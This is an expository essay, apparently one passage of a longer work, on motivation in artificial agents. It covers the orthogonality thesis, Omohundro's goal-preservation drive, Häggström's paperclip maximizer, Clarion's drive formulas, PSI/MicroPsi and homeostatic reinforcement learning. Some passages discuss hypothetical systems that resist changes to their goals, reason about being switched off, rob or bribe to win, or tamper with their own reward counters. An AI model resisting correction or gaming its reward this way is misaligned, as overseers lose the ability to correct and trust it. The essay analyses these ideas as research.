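Nagel also says that if people tried to rely entirely on reason, and pressed it hard, their lives and beliefs would collapse. This seems to favour AURELIS, because a machine that had only reason might then collapse as well, unless engineers gave it the "something more basic" that people have.

But this basic thing does not have to be non-conscious in any of the three senses. Nagel describes it as responses and habits that people don't question and could not defend without circular reasoning. These need only work without a justification. Someone reaching for an aspirin can feel the headache and say that she wants it to end, so her motive is neither unfelt nor unreportable. In a machine, the basic thing can also be symbolic. A line of code that gives a delivered parcel a value of 10 has no justification inside the program, but any programmer can read it.

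### Intelligence without better goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. For example, a brilliant system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal.

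Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

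The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this modest claim to a much stronger one about what AI systems are likely to be like. The modest claim shows that an intelligent machine need not abandon an arbitrary goal, but whether a particular machine would do so depends on how it works.

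In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will hold on to their goals by protecting their *utility functions*, the formulas that score how desirable each outcome is. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible. It would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because that change would lead it to play less chess.

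Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, but it is an instrumental goal that the robot works out from its final goal. It isn't a drive in the sense used here because it doesn't rise and fall with need the way hunger does. Bostrom dislikes the word for a similar reason, remarking that nobody would normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns.

A system can sometimes have reason to change its goals. Omohundro thinks a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. Bostrom adds that an agent might drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store and will probably never matter, or adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. In each case, the agent changes its goals because its existing goals favour the change, not because it discovers that they were meaningless.

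### Reasoning about everything except the goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this picture hard to believe. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that such a system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason about things so far removed from placing stones on a board couldn't also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call it arbitrary to suppose that the system could do the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

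They point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Bostrom's thesis seems true to them of a narrow intelligence that only looks for ways to reach a given goal, but they doubt it is true of a general one. They leave open whether a system could understand that it has the wrong goals but have no motivation to act differently, and perhaps no motivation at all.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that the system could have these thoughts and considers what would follow from them. He imagines a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and supposes that something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, the machine needs a criterion for "better". It hasn't changed its goal yet,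 so its only criterion is the number of paperclips.

Suppose the machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day and expects to run for another 100 days. It can keep its goal, switch to preserving ecosystems, or stop, and it scores each option by the paperclips it predicts:

- Keeping the goal leads to 100,000 paperclips.
- Switching leads to none.
- Stopping leads to none.

A machine built to make paperclips keeps that goal even if the belief "paperclips are pointless" is added to its memory. The belief could affect its choice by changing its prediction of how many paperclips each option produces, or by changing how it scores the options. It does neither, so each option's total stays the same. The machine could print the sentence, defend it against objections, and keep making paperclips.

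A paperclip-maximizing machine would give up its goal if doing so produced more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine accepts because refusing would leave far fewer paperclips.

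The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the simple goal of making paperclips. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the disagreement.

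His argument would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Bostrom suggests that even if they are, a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral truths fully.

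If Müller and Cannon are right, though, the machine would probably adopt different goals rather than fall into the inaction that AURELIS fears. A machine that discovered what was really important would have something to do. It would stop only if it discovered that nothing was important and if that discovery favoured inaction. It is hard to see how the discovery could do so, because if nothing matters, wasted effort doesn't matter either.

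The paperclip machine is also unlike people in having only one final goal. Someone with several can judge one by the others, as when a man gives up on a promotion because it would keep him from his children. This probably accounts for much of the reflection Müller and Cannon have in mind, and it needs no standard outside the person's own concerns. Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion about what our final goals are. That may be true of some people, but Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, and this person need not be confused.

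### Which machines would stop?

The answer depends on whether a machine's conclusions about the worth of its goals affect how it chooses actions. A payroll program draws no such conclusions, so it wouldn't stop. It resembles the mouse in Nagel's essay, which works hard to stay alive and can't see that it is only a mouse. The paperclip machine can draw such conclusions, but they don't affect its score, so it wouldn't stop either.

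An engineer could build a system that stopped pursuing goals it saw as arbitrary. Suppose a delivery robot can act on a goal only after justifying it, and every justification needs another. Parcels matter because customers want them, what customers want matters because of something else, and so on. The robot never completes the check, so it never delivers anything. This is close to what Nagel says would happen to people who relied entirely on reason. The engineer can prevent it by letting the check end at a short list of goals that need no justification.

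A robot told to deliver parcels "as long as this is worthwhile" is less predictable. If "worthwhile" means that customers are still placing orders, the robot has a sensible test for when to stop. If nobody has defined the word, whether it continues may depend on whether the program treats an unanswered question as a yes or a no.

Some machines would only seem to lose interest in their goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a chess robot that records its wins in an internal counter. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. The robot only ever played chess to raise the counter, though an observer might think it had come to find chess meaningless. The fault is in what the system counts as success, much as with Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic.

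Other machines might pursue their goals for too long. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, then test whether that count was right, and then test that result too. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but if testing didn't lower the agent's score and no other action scored higher, it would have no reason to stop. Its designers would have to give it one, such as a penalty for each test.

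Language models don't fit neatly into either group. The paperclip machine's belief that paperclips are pointless is separate from the formula that scores its options. But if someone tells a language model that its task is meaningless, that sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step. The sentence could therefore change what the model does, even if the model has no settled view about meaning.

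## What do drives add beneath explicit goals?

A delivery robot with two goals can follow a fixed order, such as charging before delivering parcels. An animal has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and which of these matters most can change within a minute. To handle such changes, Ron Sun's model Clarion places drives beneath explicit goals. Its designers claim that the drives come first and that explicit goals only "clarify and supplement" them.

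Wilson and colleagues call drives "implicit", meaning both unreportable and non-symbolic. They still define drives broadly as "internally felt needs", though Clarion itself presumably feels nothing. In their view, people have little access to the process that generates drives. Someone can feel very hungry without being able to say how the smell from a bakery and the hours since breakfast combined to make her that hungry.

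### Four things an agent has to manage

Wilson and colleagues list four requirements for an agent that has to look after itself:

- *Sustainability*: it attends to essential needs, such as food and safety.
- *Purposefulness*: it chooses actions by some standard and not at random.
- *Focus*: it keeps at an activity long enough to get somewhere, but can give it up when necessary.
- *Adaptivity*: it learns, so that it gets better at the other three.

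An explicit goal such as "deliver this parcel" gives an agent focus and some purpose. Sun argues that an agent with no goals would act haphazardly or fall back on rigid reflexes. But the parcel goal doesn't keep the battery charged or give the agent anything to do after the parcel arrives. Wilson and colleagues conclude that simple explicit goals alone can't account for motivation, and that implicit processes are "primary and more essential".

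They cite psychologists such as Abraham Maslow and Clark Hull in support, so this is mainly a claim about people, and it doesn't follow that every agent needs drives. A robot with an explicit rule to keep its battery above 30% meets the first requirement, at least in a simple way.

Sun set out the theory in 2009 in *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*. He divided the built-in drives into low-level ones, mostly for bodily needs, and high-level ones, mostly for social needs. Slides by Wilson and colleagues list eleven high-level drives, including achievement, fairness, honour and curiosity. An agent can also acquire new drives through conditioning or from instructions.

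Clarion turns drives into action in three steps. First, it calculates the strength of every drive from the agent's internal state and surroundings. It uses those strengths to choose one explicit goal, such as "find food". Then it chooses an action that suits both the goal and the situation, using either written rules or a trained neural network.

### How strong is a drive?

The general formula is:

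strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The *deficit* is how far the agent is from having what it needs, or how sensitive it is to that need. The *stimulus* is how relevant the current situation is to the drive, so for hunger it is high when food is nearby. The *gain* sets how much the drive counts, and the *baseline* is the drive's minimum strength.

Wilson and colleagues give slightly different formulas for food and danger, in which "max" means the larger of two numbers:

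- food = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)
- danger = 0.98 × stimulus × certainty

Certainty takes the place of the deficit in the danger formula. (A later set of slides, by Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012), in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, keeps the formula but calls this term "sensitivity".)

Suppose a hungry animal with a food deficit of 0.8 hears a noise in the bushes. It can't see any food, so its food stimulus is only 0.1. The noise gives a danger stimulus of 0.6, and the animal's certainty that the noise is a threat is 0.5. The food drive is 0.95 × max(0.24, 0.08), which is 0.228. The danger drive is 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.294, so the danger drive is stronger.

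The animal then notices food a few steps away, and the food stimulus rises to 0.9. Its food drive is now 0.95 × 0.72, or 0.684, more than twice the danger drive. The animal is no hungrier than before, but it has an opportunity to eat.

The 0.30 in the formula gives a starving animal a drive to look for food even when it sees none. If Clarion simply multiplied the deficit by the stimulus, that drive would be zero. The danger formula has no such minimum, so an animal that detects no sign of a predator isn't afraid of one. The drive for company has a baseline of 0.20, so it is always slightly active.

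Under the food formula, someone with a deficit of zero has no food drive, however good the cake looks, so the formula cannot explain why people order dessert when they are full. A modeller could count a sweet tooth as part of the deficit, since the definition includes sensitivity as well as bodily need, but this would make the theory harder to test.

### From several drives to one goal

In the method that Wilson and colleagues prefer, each drive counts toward several goals. For each goal, Clarion multiplies the strength of each drive by its relevance to that goal, meaning how well the goal has satisfied the drive in the past, and adds up the results. It then selects the goal with the highest total, so the strongest drive doesn't necessarily determine the choice.

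Suppose the animal can go after food where it is, hide, or return to its burrow, which is fairly safe and has a little food in it. With some invented relevance values, the scores are:

| Goal | Relevance to food | Relevance to danger | Score with no food in sight | Score with food in sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get food here | 0.9 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.616 |
| Hide | 0 | 0.9 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Return to burrow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.313 | 0.587 |

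With no food in sight, the animal goes back to its burrow. Hiding would do more to satisfy the danger drive, which is its strongest, but going to the burrow helps satisfy both drives. Clarion can also use a winner-take-all method, which would count only the danger drive and make the animal hide. Once food is in sight, the animal goes to eat it.

Once eating has reduced the deficit from 0.8 to about 0.69, returning to the burrow scores higher than eating. The animal would leave after a few mouthfuls, get slightly hungrier on the way, and turn back. Clarion prevents this by giving a bonus to the current goal. With a bonus of 0.1, the animal goes on eating until its deficit is about 0.30.

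The animal can still interrupt its meal for something more urgent. If a predator came into view early in the meal and both numbers in the danger formula rose to 1, returning to the burrow would score 0.998. Eating would score at most 0.716, even with the bonus, so the animal would run.

An interrupted goal can stay on a list, where its activation fades after the agent last sets it. An animal may therefore return to a meal it left a minute ago but not to one it left yesterday. The agent can thus drop a goal without concluding that it is impossible, which Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal did not allow.

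Drives can also affect effort. *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024), a recent paper on Clarion, weighs the effort of careful, rule-guided thought against the value of the goal. The model tends to use more of this thought when the goal's value exceeds the effort. One simulation sets the effort at 0.16. If the achievement drive is 0.7, and reaching the goal would satisfy it to a degree of 0.9, the goal's value is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the effort is worthwhile. But the work gradually satisfies the drive and so weakens it. When the drive falls below about 0.18, the goal's value falls below 0.16, and the model relies more on habit.

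### What the simulations test

Wilson and colleagues compare one of their simulations directly with human results. In an experiment by Lambert and colleagues (2003), people saw a Black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Some people answered privately, while others expected their answers to become public. The results were used to estimate *control*, roughly how often people responded to the object rather than the stereotype. This estimate is the rate of correct answers when the face and object fitted the stereotype minus the rate of stereotyped errors when they didn't.

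In the Clarion simulation, expecting an audience strengthens a drive for honour, which here works much like anxiety. A little of this drive makes the model rely more on explicit rules, but a lot makes it rely on them less. If *x* is the strength of the drive, the chance of using the rules is −0.38*x*² + 0.20*x* + 0.58. This peaks at about 0.61 when *x* is 0.26 and falls to 0.53 when *x* is 0.71.

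People's control estimates in private were 0.61 after Black faces and 0.60 after white faces. When people expected an audience, both estimates were 0.53. The model's estimates were 0.60 in private and 0.52 in public for both kinds of face.

This close fit wasn't hard to achieve, because the model had to match effectively two averages and its curve alone has three constants. The model also came close to people's bias when control failed, but only because the modellers had already trained its neural network on the estimate of that bias.

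A bigger limitation is that the drive played no part in setting the goal. The task was always to name the object, and the drive only changed how the model did this. The simulation therefore modestly supports the idea that a drive affects how people think, but it doesn't test whether goals need drives beneath them.

Gomez and Sun's simulation has a similar limitation. They modelled an experiment in which people who had first ignored distracting words did slightly worse on memory tests than people who hadn't. They report that the difference between the human groups was not statistically significant and that they did not attempt a quantitative fit. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that Clarion's own account describes its coverage of motivation as rudimentary.

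### Needs that change how an agent thinks

PSI, a theory of motivated behaviour developed by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, also begins with needs but focuses more on how they affect thinking. The AI researcher Joscha Bach extended it in a model called MicroPsi.

As Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe it, a MicroPsi agent has a small set of bodily, social and cognitive needs and tries to keep each near a set value (homeostasis). When a need moves away from that value, the agent registers an *urge*. It learns its goals by experiencing which situations and actions satisfy or frustrate its urges. A *motive* is an urge combined with one of these goals and a plan for reaching it.

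PSI theory also includes *modulators*, general settings that affect how an agent perceives, thinks and acts. Someone running for a train notices less of her surroundings and is unlikely to reconsider where she is going. If she were early, she would have the same goal but pursue it differently. *Humanoid Robots as Agents of Human Consciousness Expansion* (2017) describes emotions in PSI theory as different combinations of modulator settings, together with pleasure or distress, the state of the agent's urges, and physical sensations. The theory does not treat emotions as separate modules.

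Programmers have built parts of this. OpenPsi, the motivational part of the AI system OpenCog, began as a version of MicroPsi. *Humanoid Robots as Agents of Human Consciousness Expansion* describes its use in Hanson robots, where emotional settings influenced the choice of actions and the robots could express emotion through movement and tone of voice. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) mentions earlier work with simple agents in a simulated 3D world, but calls this line of research "in some ways crude and oversimplified".

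Clarion can also change general settings, such as how fast the agent learns or how much it relies on rules, as the honour drive did in the stereotyping simulation. The two approaches therefore differ more in emphasis than in principle.

### A design for conversational agents

Mikeda and Goertzel propose conversational agents based on OpenPsi. The agents' needs include competence, affiliation, reducing uncertainty and nurturing people. Each need has an acceptable range, because an agent that tried to nurture people as much as possible would never leave them alone.

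The strength of an urge depends on the gap between a need's target and its current level:

urge = importance × *f*(target − current level)

The function *f* is curved so that the urge grows faster than the gap. In an invented example, a gap of 0.2 produces an urge of 0.05, a gap of 0.4 produces 0.27, and a gap of 0.8 produces 0.95. Doubling the first gap makes the urge more than five times as strong. An agent with this curve can ignore minor problems but will respond quickly to a serious one.

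The needs and urges then set six modulators:

- *Valence*: how pleasant or unpleasant the agent's overall state is.
- *Arousal*: how fast it processes information and how ready it is to act.
- *Dominance*: whether it tends to approach or avoid things.
- *Resolution level*: how much detail it considers.
- *Focus*: how firmly it holds on to its current goal.
- *Exteroception*: how far it attends to the user and the dialogue, and not to its own reflections.

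Focus has much the same purpose as Clarion's bonus for the current goal, but it varies with the strength and urgency of that goal. The modulators act before the agent interprets what the user said, so the agent can interpret the same sentence differently in different states.

In Mikeda and Goertzel's example, a user asks a research assistant to summarise the literature on sleep and memory. The request is so broad that it sharply increases the assistant's need for certainty. The assistant could start searching immediately, write a provisional summary, or ask the user to be more specific. It asks, because a question serves its needs for competence and certainty better than a long search on the wrong subject.

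To score an action for a particular goal, the agent combines the considerations in favour using a *geometric mean* (for two numbers, the square root of their product). Considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while two of 0.5 give 0.5, so one very good feature does not make up for a very bad one. Each objection then reduces the score, and an objection of 1 reduces it to zero. In urgent situations, the agent gives more weight to a faster method based mainly on its most pressing need.

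The design also includes a "feeling", which is a label, such as "concern" or "curiosity", for the current combination of needs and modulators. Mikeda and Goertzel do not claim that the agent experiences anything. They say that feelings prepare the agent's decision, but none of their later formulas uses the feeling as an input. A programmer could delete the label from the design as written, and the agent would choose the same actions. This resembles Suri's view of people, in which one process produces both the feeling and the action.

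No part of this design has to be unreportable. The urges vary in strength, but a person could read every one. Mikeda and Goertzel want motivation to be an "inspectable control structure", so that people can trace what the agent says to its needs and the action it selected.

Nobody has yet tested the design as a whole. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and, by its own account, does not describe "a complete implemented system". The research assistant and a companion agent that guides meditation exist only as worked examples. They show how the parts are meant to fit together, but not whether the agent would behave better than a language model with a well-written prompt.

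### LIDA's conscious stage

LIDA, another model of the mind, follows the psychologist Bernard Baars in giving consciousness a specific function. Its attention process selects information and brings it to a stage labeled conscious. According to Subasioglu and Subasioglu, LIDA's motivation comes from feelings and emotions rather than built-in drives.

In this respect LIDA differs from Clarion, which handles most motivation at the implicit level. But "conscious" here is the name of a stage in a program, and a program can have a stage with that name without experiencing anything. LIDA also provides little evidence yet about how well feelings motivate an agent, because this part of the model is conceptual and has not been implemented.

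### Can a drive be written as a rule?

Clarion's designers face an awkward question about what drives add, because explicit instructions alone could do what the drives do. A programmer could write the rule "On every cycle, set the food drive to 0.95 times the larger of 0.30 × deficit and stimulus × deficit." Other rules could add up the scores for each goal and choose the goal with the highest total. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* observes that goal selection is fairly easy to make explicit in symbolic models, and includes Sun's work among its examples.

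One simulation used even less than this, with two fixed numbers standing in for the drives. *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, by Brooks, Wilson and Sun, modelled an air traffic control game in which people landed fewer planes when they had a very difficult target than when they were just trying to do their best. The theory was that the target affected people's drives, which made them rely more on explicit rules before they had learned the task. These effects were constant within each condition, so the team directly set the model's chance of using its rules, at 20% with a target and 5% without one. The model reproduced the general pattern in the human results.

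If rules can replace drives, we need to ask which property of drives made them useful. We could find out by changing one property at a time and seeing what happens to a hungry animal.

If a neural network replaced the food formula and gave exactly the same answers, the animal would behave as before, although its programmer would find the drive harder to understand. Learned quantities are useful when nobody knows how to write the formula, such as for judging from a camera image whether food is likely to be nearby. But a written formula could use the network's estimate as its stimulus. Brooks and colleagues explain that Clarion uses networks for implicit knowledge because a network's individual units usually have no clear meaning, just as people find their own implicit knowledge hard to access. That is a good reason to use networks in a model of people, but it doesn't show that an agent needs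 networks in order to be motivated.

Suppose the part of the agent that handles goals can read every drive and the formula behind it. The agent could report that its food drive is 0.684 because it is hungry and food is close, and it would still go and eat. Making the drives unreportable therefore seems to add nothing here.

The goal level can safely read the drives, but letting it change them freely would be dangerous. An agent that wanted to finish a job could set its food deficit to zero and then starve. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic exploited a similar weakness. People usually lack both kinds of access, since we can neither see how our hunger is produced nor turn it off by deciding to. This may be why we are tempted to think a drive has to be hidden to work.

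The result is different if each drive is either on (above 0.2) or off, instead of graded. With no food in sight, the animal's food and danger drives are both on, and it can't tell which is stronger. A programmer could write a rule for every combination of strengths, but the slides list at least 16 built-in drives, and with ten levels each there would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> combinations. Multiplying and adding the strengths handles every combination without separate rules.

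Calculating all the drives together and continuously also matters. An animal that calculated only the drive behind its current goal would not respond to a predator while eating, and one that calculated its drives only after finishing a goal would not respond until the meal was over. Continuous drives also provide new goals when the old ones run out. The delivery robot with an empty list halted because nothing in it was still tracking its needs.

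So the benefit seems to come from drives being graded, parallel and always on. A list of explicit goals has none of these properties by itself, and to that extent Clarion's designers are right that simple goals aren't enough. But explicit rules can supply all three if the program runs them on every cycle. Simon's 1967 interrupt system did something like this for hunger and thirst. Drive strengths are non-symbolic in the loosest sense, because they are graded, but the formulas that produce them can be as readable as Stockfish's old scoring formula.

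This conclusion depends on small examples, and a direct comparison would be more convincing. Researchers could give one agent Clarion's drives and another explicit goals with ordinary priority numbers, then see which looked after itself better in an unfamiliar environment. The stereotyping and air traffic simulations did not make this comparison. I expect the outcome would depend mostly on how well the priority numbers kept up with changes in the agent's needs.

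Clarion can learn from experience which goals satisfy a drive. But its designers still set the basic standards, as they would with explicit rules, by choosing the built-in drives and the constants in the formulas.

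## Can motivation be learned from reward?

Clarion's designers wrote the formula for every drive by hand. In reinforcement learning, designers write only a rule for scoring outcomes, and the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour scores well. The agent therefore learns most of what starts and directs its behaviour. "Non-conscious" here mainly means non-symbolic, but it also means unreportable, because an agent may be unable to state what it has learned to pursue.

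### How reward shapes behaviour

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 20 each time it hands over a parcel, and nothing otherwise. For each action in each place, it keeps an estimate of the total reward it can expect to follow, with later rewards counting for less. It then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses an action, usually the one with the highest estimate but occasionally a random one, so that it tries new things.
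2. It registers the reward and its new location.
3. It compares this result with its estimate. The difference is the *prediction error*.
4. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the result.

In a common method called *Q-learning*, the formula is:

error = reward + γ × (best estimate in the new place) − old estimate

The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the robot is at a junction and its estimate for turning left is 4. It turns left, receives no reward, and reaches a lift, where its best action has an estimate of 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4, or 5. If the robot corrects a tenth of each error, its estimate for turning left rises to 4.5, because turning left led to an action with a higher estimate. Over many trips, value spreads back from the customer's door to the start of the route.

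A robot in a small building could keep these estimates in a table. A robot with a camera needs a neural network to produce them, and each error slightly adjusts a huge number of connections. No single connection stands for "deliver parcels", so what the robot has learned is non-symbolic. The reward rule can still be simple. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned all its chess strategy by playing against itself for a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

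The agent doesn't have to represent the reward. In some methods, the network produces a probability for each action and uses estimates of future reward only during training. Engineers can then remove both the estimates and the reward, and the robot will go on delivering parcels. It may also have learned to pursue something they didn't intend. If every customer during training stood on a red mat, the robot may have learned to go to red mats rather than to customers. It couldn't report which of the two it was pursuing, and an engineer would have trouble telling from the network's connections.

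A robot that is still learning can give up on an action that no longer earns reward. If a customer moves away, visits to the old address earn nothing, and the robot's estimate of the reward for going there falls until another action has a higher estimate. But if the engineers have switched learning off, the robot may keep going to the old address.

### Reward from the body's needs

The delivery robot gets 20 for a parcel whatever state it is in, but a meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build this into the definition of reward. They use "drive" for a single number that combines all the animal's needs. With one internal variable, the simplest version is:

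drive = distance between the current level and the set point

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

The same meal can be rewarding or punishing, depending on the agent's state before it eats. Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 30. An agent at 60 goes to 90, so its drive falls from 40 to 10 and its reward is +30. An agent at 95 goes to 125, so its drive rises from 5 to 25 and its reward is −20.

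The general formula covers any number of variables. If *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on are their distances from their set points, then:

drive = (*d*<sub>1</sub><sup>n</sup> + *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>n</sup> + …)<sup>1/m</sup>

Keramati and Gutkin show that the theory matches more of what animals do if *n* is greater than *m* and both are greater than 1. For example, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the set point. A snack that adds 10 units then gives a reward of 40² − 30² = 700 to an agent at 60, but 20² − 10² = 300 to an agent at 80. In the simplest version, both would get a reward of 10. If the agent at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the snack's reward falls to about 427, because thirst makes food less rewarding.

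The theory also gives a reason for discounting future rewards. Suppose an agent starts at 60 and has two steps to reach 100. It could go straight there, earning +40 and then 0, or drop to 20 first, earning −40 and then +80. Both routes add up to 40, so an agent that didn't discount would have no reason to avoid nearly starving on the way. If the second reward counts for only 0.9 of its value, the direct route is worth 40 and the other is worth 32. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for an agent that discounts, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps its variables closest to their set points, with deviations in the near future counting most.

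An agent of this kind can learn to act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but when researchers gave animals a daily injection after a distinctive cue, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the animals got the cue without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance left them closer to the set point once the alcohol took effect. If the theory is right, animals can also learn voluntary actions this way, such as pressing a lever for heat when a cue predicts cold.

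An engineer could give the delivery robot a set point for its battery and let it learn how to reach the dock and when to go. A real body is harder to regulate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this research, points out that organisms have to estimate their internal states accurately and manage variables that change at different speeds and sometimes conflict.

### Feeding a partner

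In experiments, capuchin monkeys with food shared it through a mesh with neighbours who had none. Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated a similar situation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* to find out when agents that learn from homeostatic rewards will feed each other.

In the simplest version, one agent, the Possessor, controls all the food. At each step it can eat or pass food to its Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

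In Yoshida and Man's formula, the Possessor's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. Eating when its energy is low therefore earns a reward of about 2.94, leaving out a scaling constant. Once its energy is high, eating keeps it high but earns no reward, whereas passing food carries a one-in-ten risk of losing 2.94. An agent that counts only its own needs should therefore never pass food, and after training the agents rarely did.

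Yoshida and Man then let the Possessor observe the Partner's energy, which made no real difference. In another version, the Possessor couldn't observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted as its own. Feeding a hungry Partner now earned the Possessor a reward of about 1.47, while the risk to itself reduced its reward by only about 0.29 on average. These agents passed food often, and the pairs survived much longer. Possessors that both observed the Partner's energy and shared its drive were more selective, passing food more often when the Partner's energy was low.

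The pattern held when the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it along a corridor. In another experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on the Partner's internal state. It learned to interpret these numbers by practising on its own. In the corridor, pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the Possessor had only this information, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when its drive was also coupled to the Partner's. The task was easier than reading a stranger's face, because both agents produced their expressions in the same way.

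The first result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. A version in an open field is a little more informative. Either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it, so an agent might have benefited from keeping a possible rescuer alive. Agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help, but accidents were rare, so the benefit may have been too distant to learn.

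In these simulations, accurate information about a need didn't motivate the agent to meet it until the need affected the agent's reward. Similarly, Schmidt's patients with auto-activation deficit registered the money but didn't squeeze harder for it. Yoshida and Man call this coupling of need to reward "affective empathy", but it multiplies the Partner's drive by 0.5 and adds the result, which works whether or not the agent feels anything.

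### One network with changing needs

Very salty food normally repels rats, but it attracts them after a diet low in sodium. *Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021) represents this by multiplying the physical reward by a motivation value, such as −1 for a rat with enough salt and +1 for a rat without enough. A neural network receives the motivation value and the agent's location as inputs. An alternative, as *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) explains, is to learn a separate set of actions for each need, but an agent with four needs would then have to learn about the world four times.

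Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated house whose four rooms provided food, water, sleep and play. The agent's motivation for each resource rose by 1 at every step, up to a maximum, and fell to zero when the agent got that resource. The reward for entering a room equalled the agent's motivation for what the room provided.

If the maximum is high, an agent that stays in one room earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, an average of 0.5 per step. An agent that alternates between two rooms earns 1 per step. An agent that makes a circuit of the house, spending three steps in each room, earns 9, 0 and 1 in each, an average of about 3.33 per step. If the maximum is only 1, the circuit earns an average of about 0.67 per step, and the agent does better to alternate between two rooms.

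Networks that received their motivations as an input learned these strategies. At intermediate maximums, they learned a slower version of the two-room strategy. The team also trained 41 networks without the motivation input, though their rewards still depended on motivation. Only one learned the full circuit, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. Networks were therefore usually bad at meeting their needs unless they received those needs as numbers, but the needs didn't have to be expressed in words.

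The team then trained a single network with the maximum as an extra input. The network switched strategies as soon as the maximum changed, without changes to its connections. When the researchers set the maximum to 15, higher than any value used in training, the network made the circuit with an extra pause in one room and earned slightly more, about 3.36 per step. In another test, one room's motivation could rise to 10 while the others stopped at 1. The agent spent most of its time near that room, and the team compares this behavior to smoking. Agents that discounted the future heavily went back into the room almost immediately instead of letting the craving build up.

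Shuvaev and colleagues also compared a network with recordings from the ventral pallidum, the region that responded to hidden coins in Pessiglione's experiment. They recorded 149 neurons in three mice that had learned which tones predicted water and which predicted a puff of air. Rewards and punishments came in separate blocks. Of these, 55 neurons were more active when the mice expected rewards and 19 when they expected punishments. Their background activity differed between blocks even on trials when the same tone predicted that nothing would happen.

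A network trained on a similar task developed two opposed groups of units, whose background activity also changed between blocks. Without the motivation input, the two groups still formed but their background activity didn't change. The resemblance is real, but the test wasn't very demanding, because the motivation input indicated the current block. The team's earlier work also suggests that the ventral pallidum lacks the internal connections that the network relied on, so they think the matching circuit may be elsewhere, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex.

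### Rewarding curiosity

A homeostatic agent can't improve its state when every variable is at its set point, so it has no reason to act until one of them changes. Animals in that state often explore or play. Researchers try to produce similar behavior by rewarding an agent for learning.

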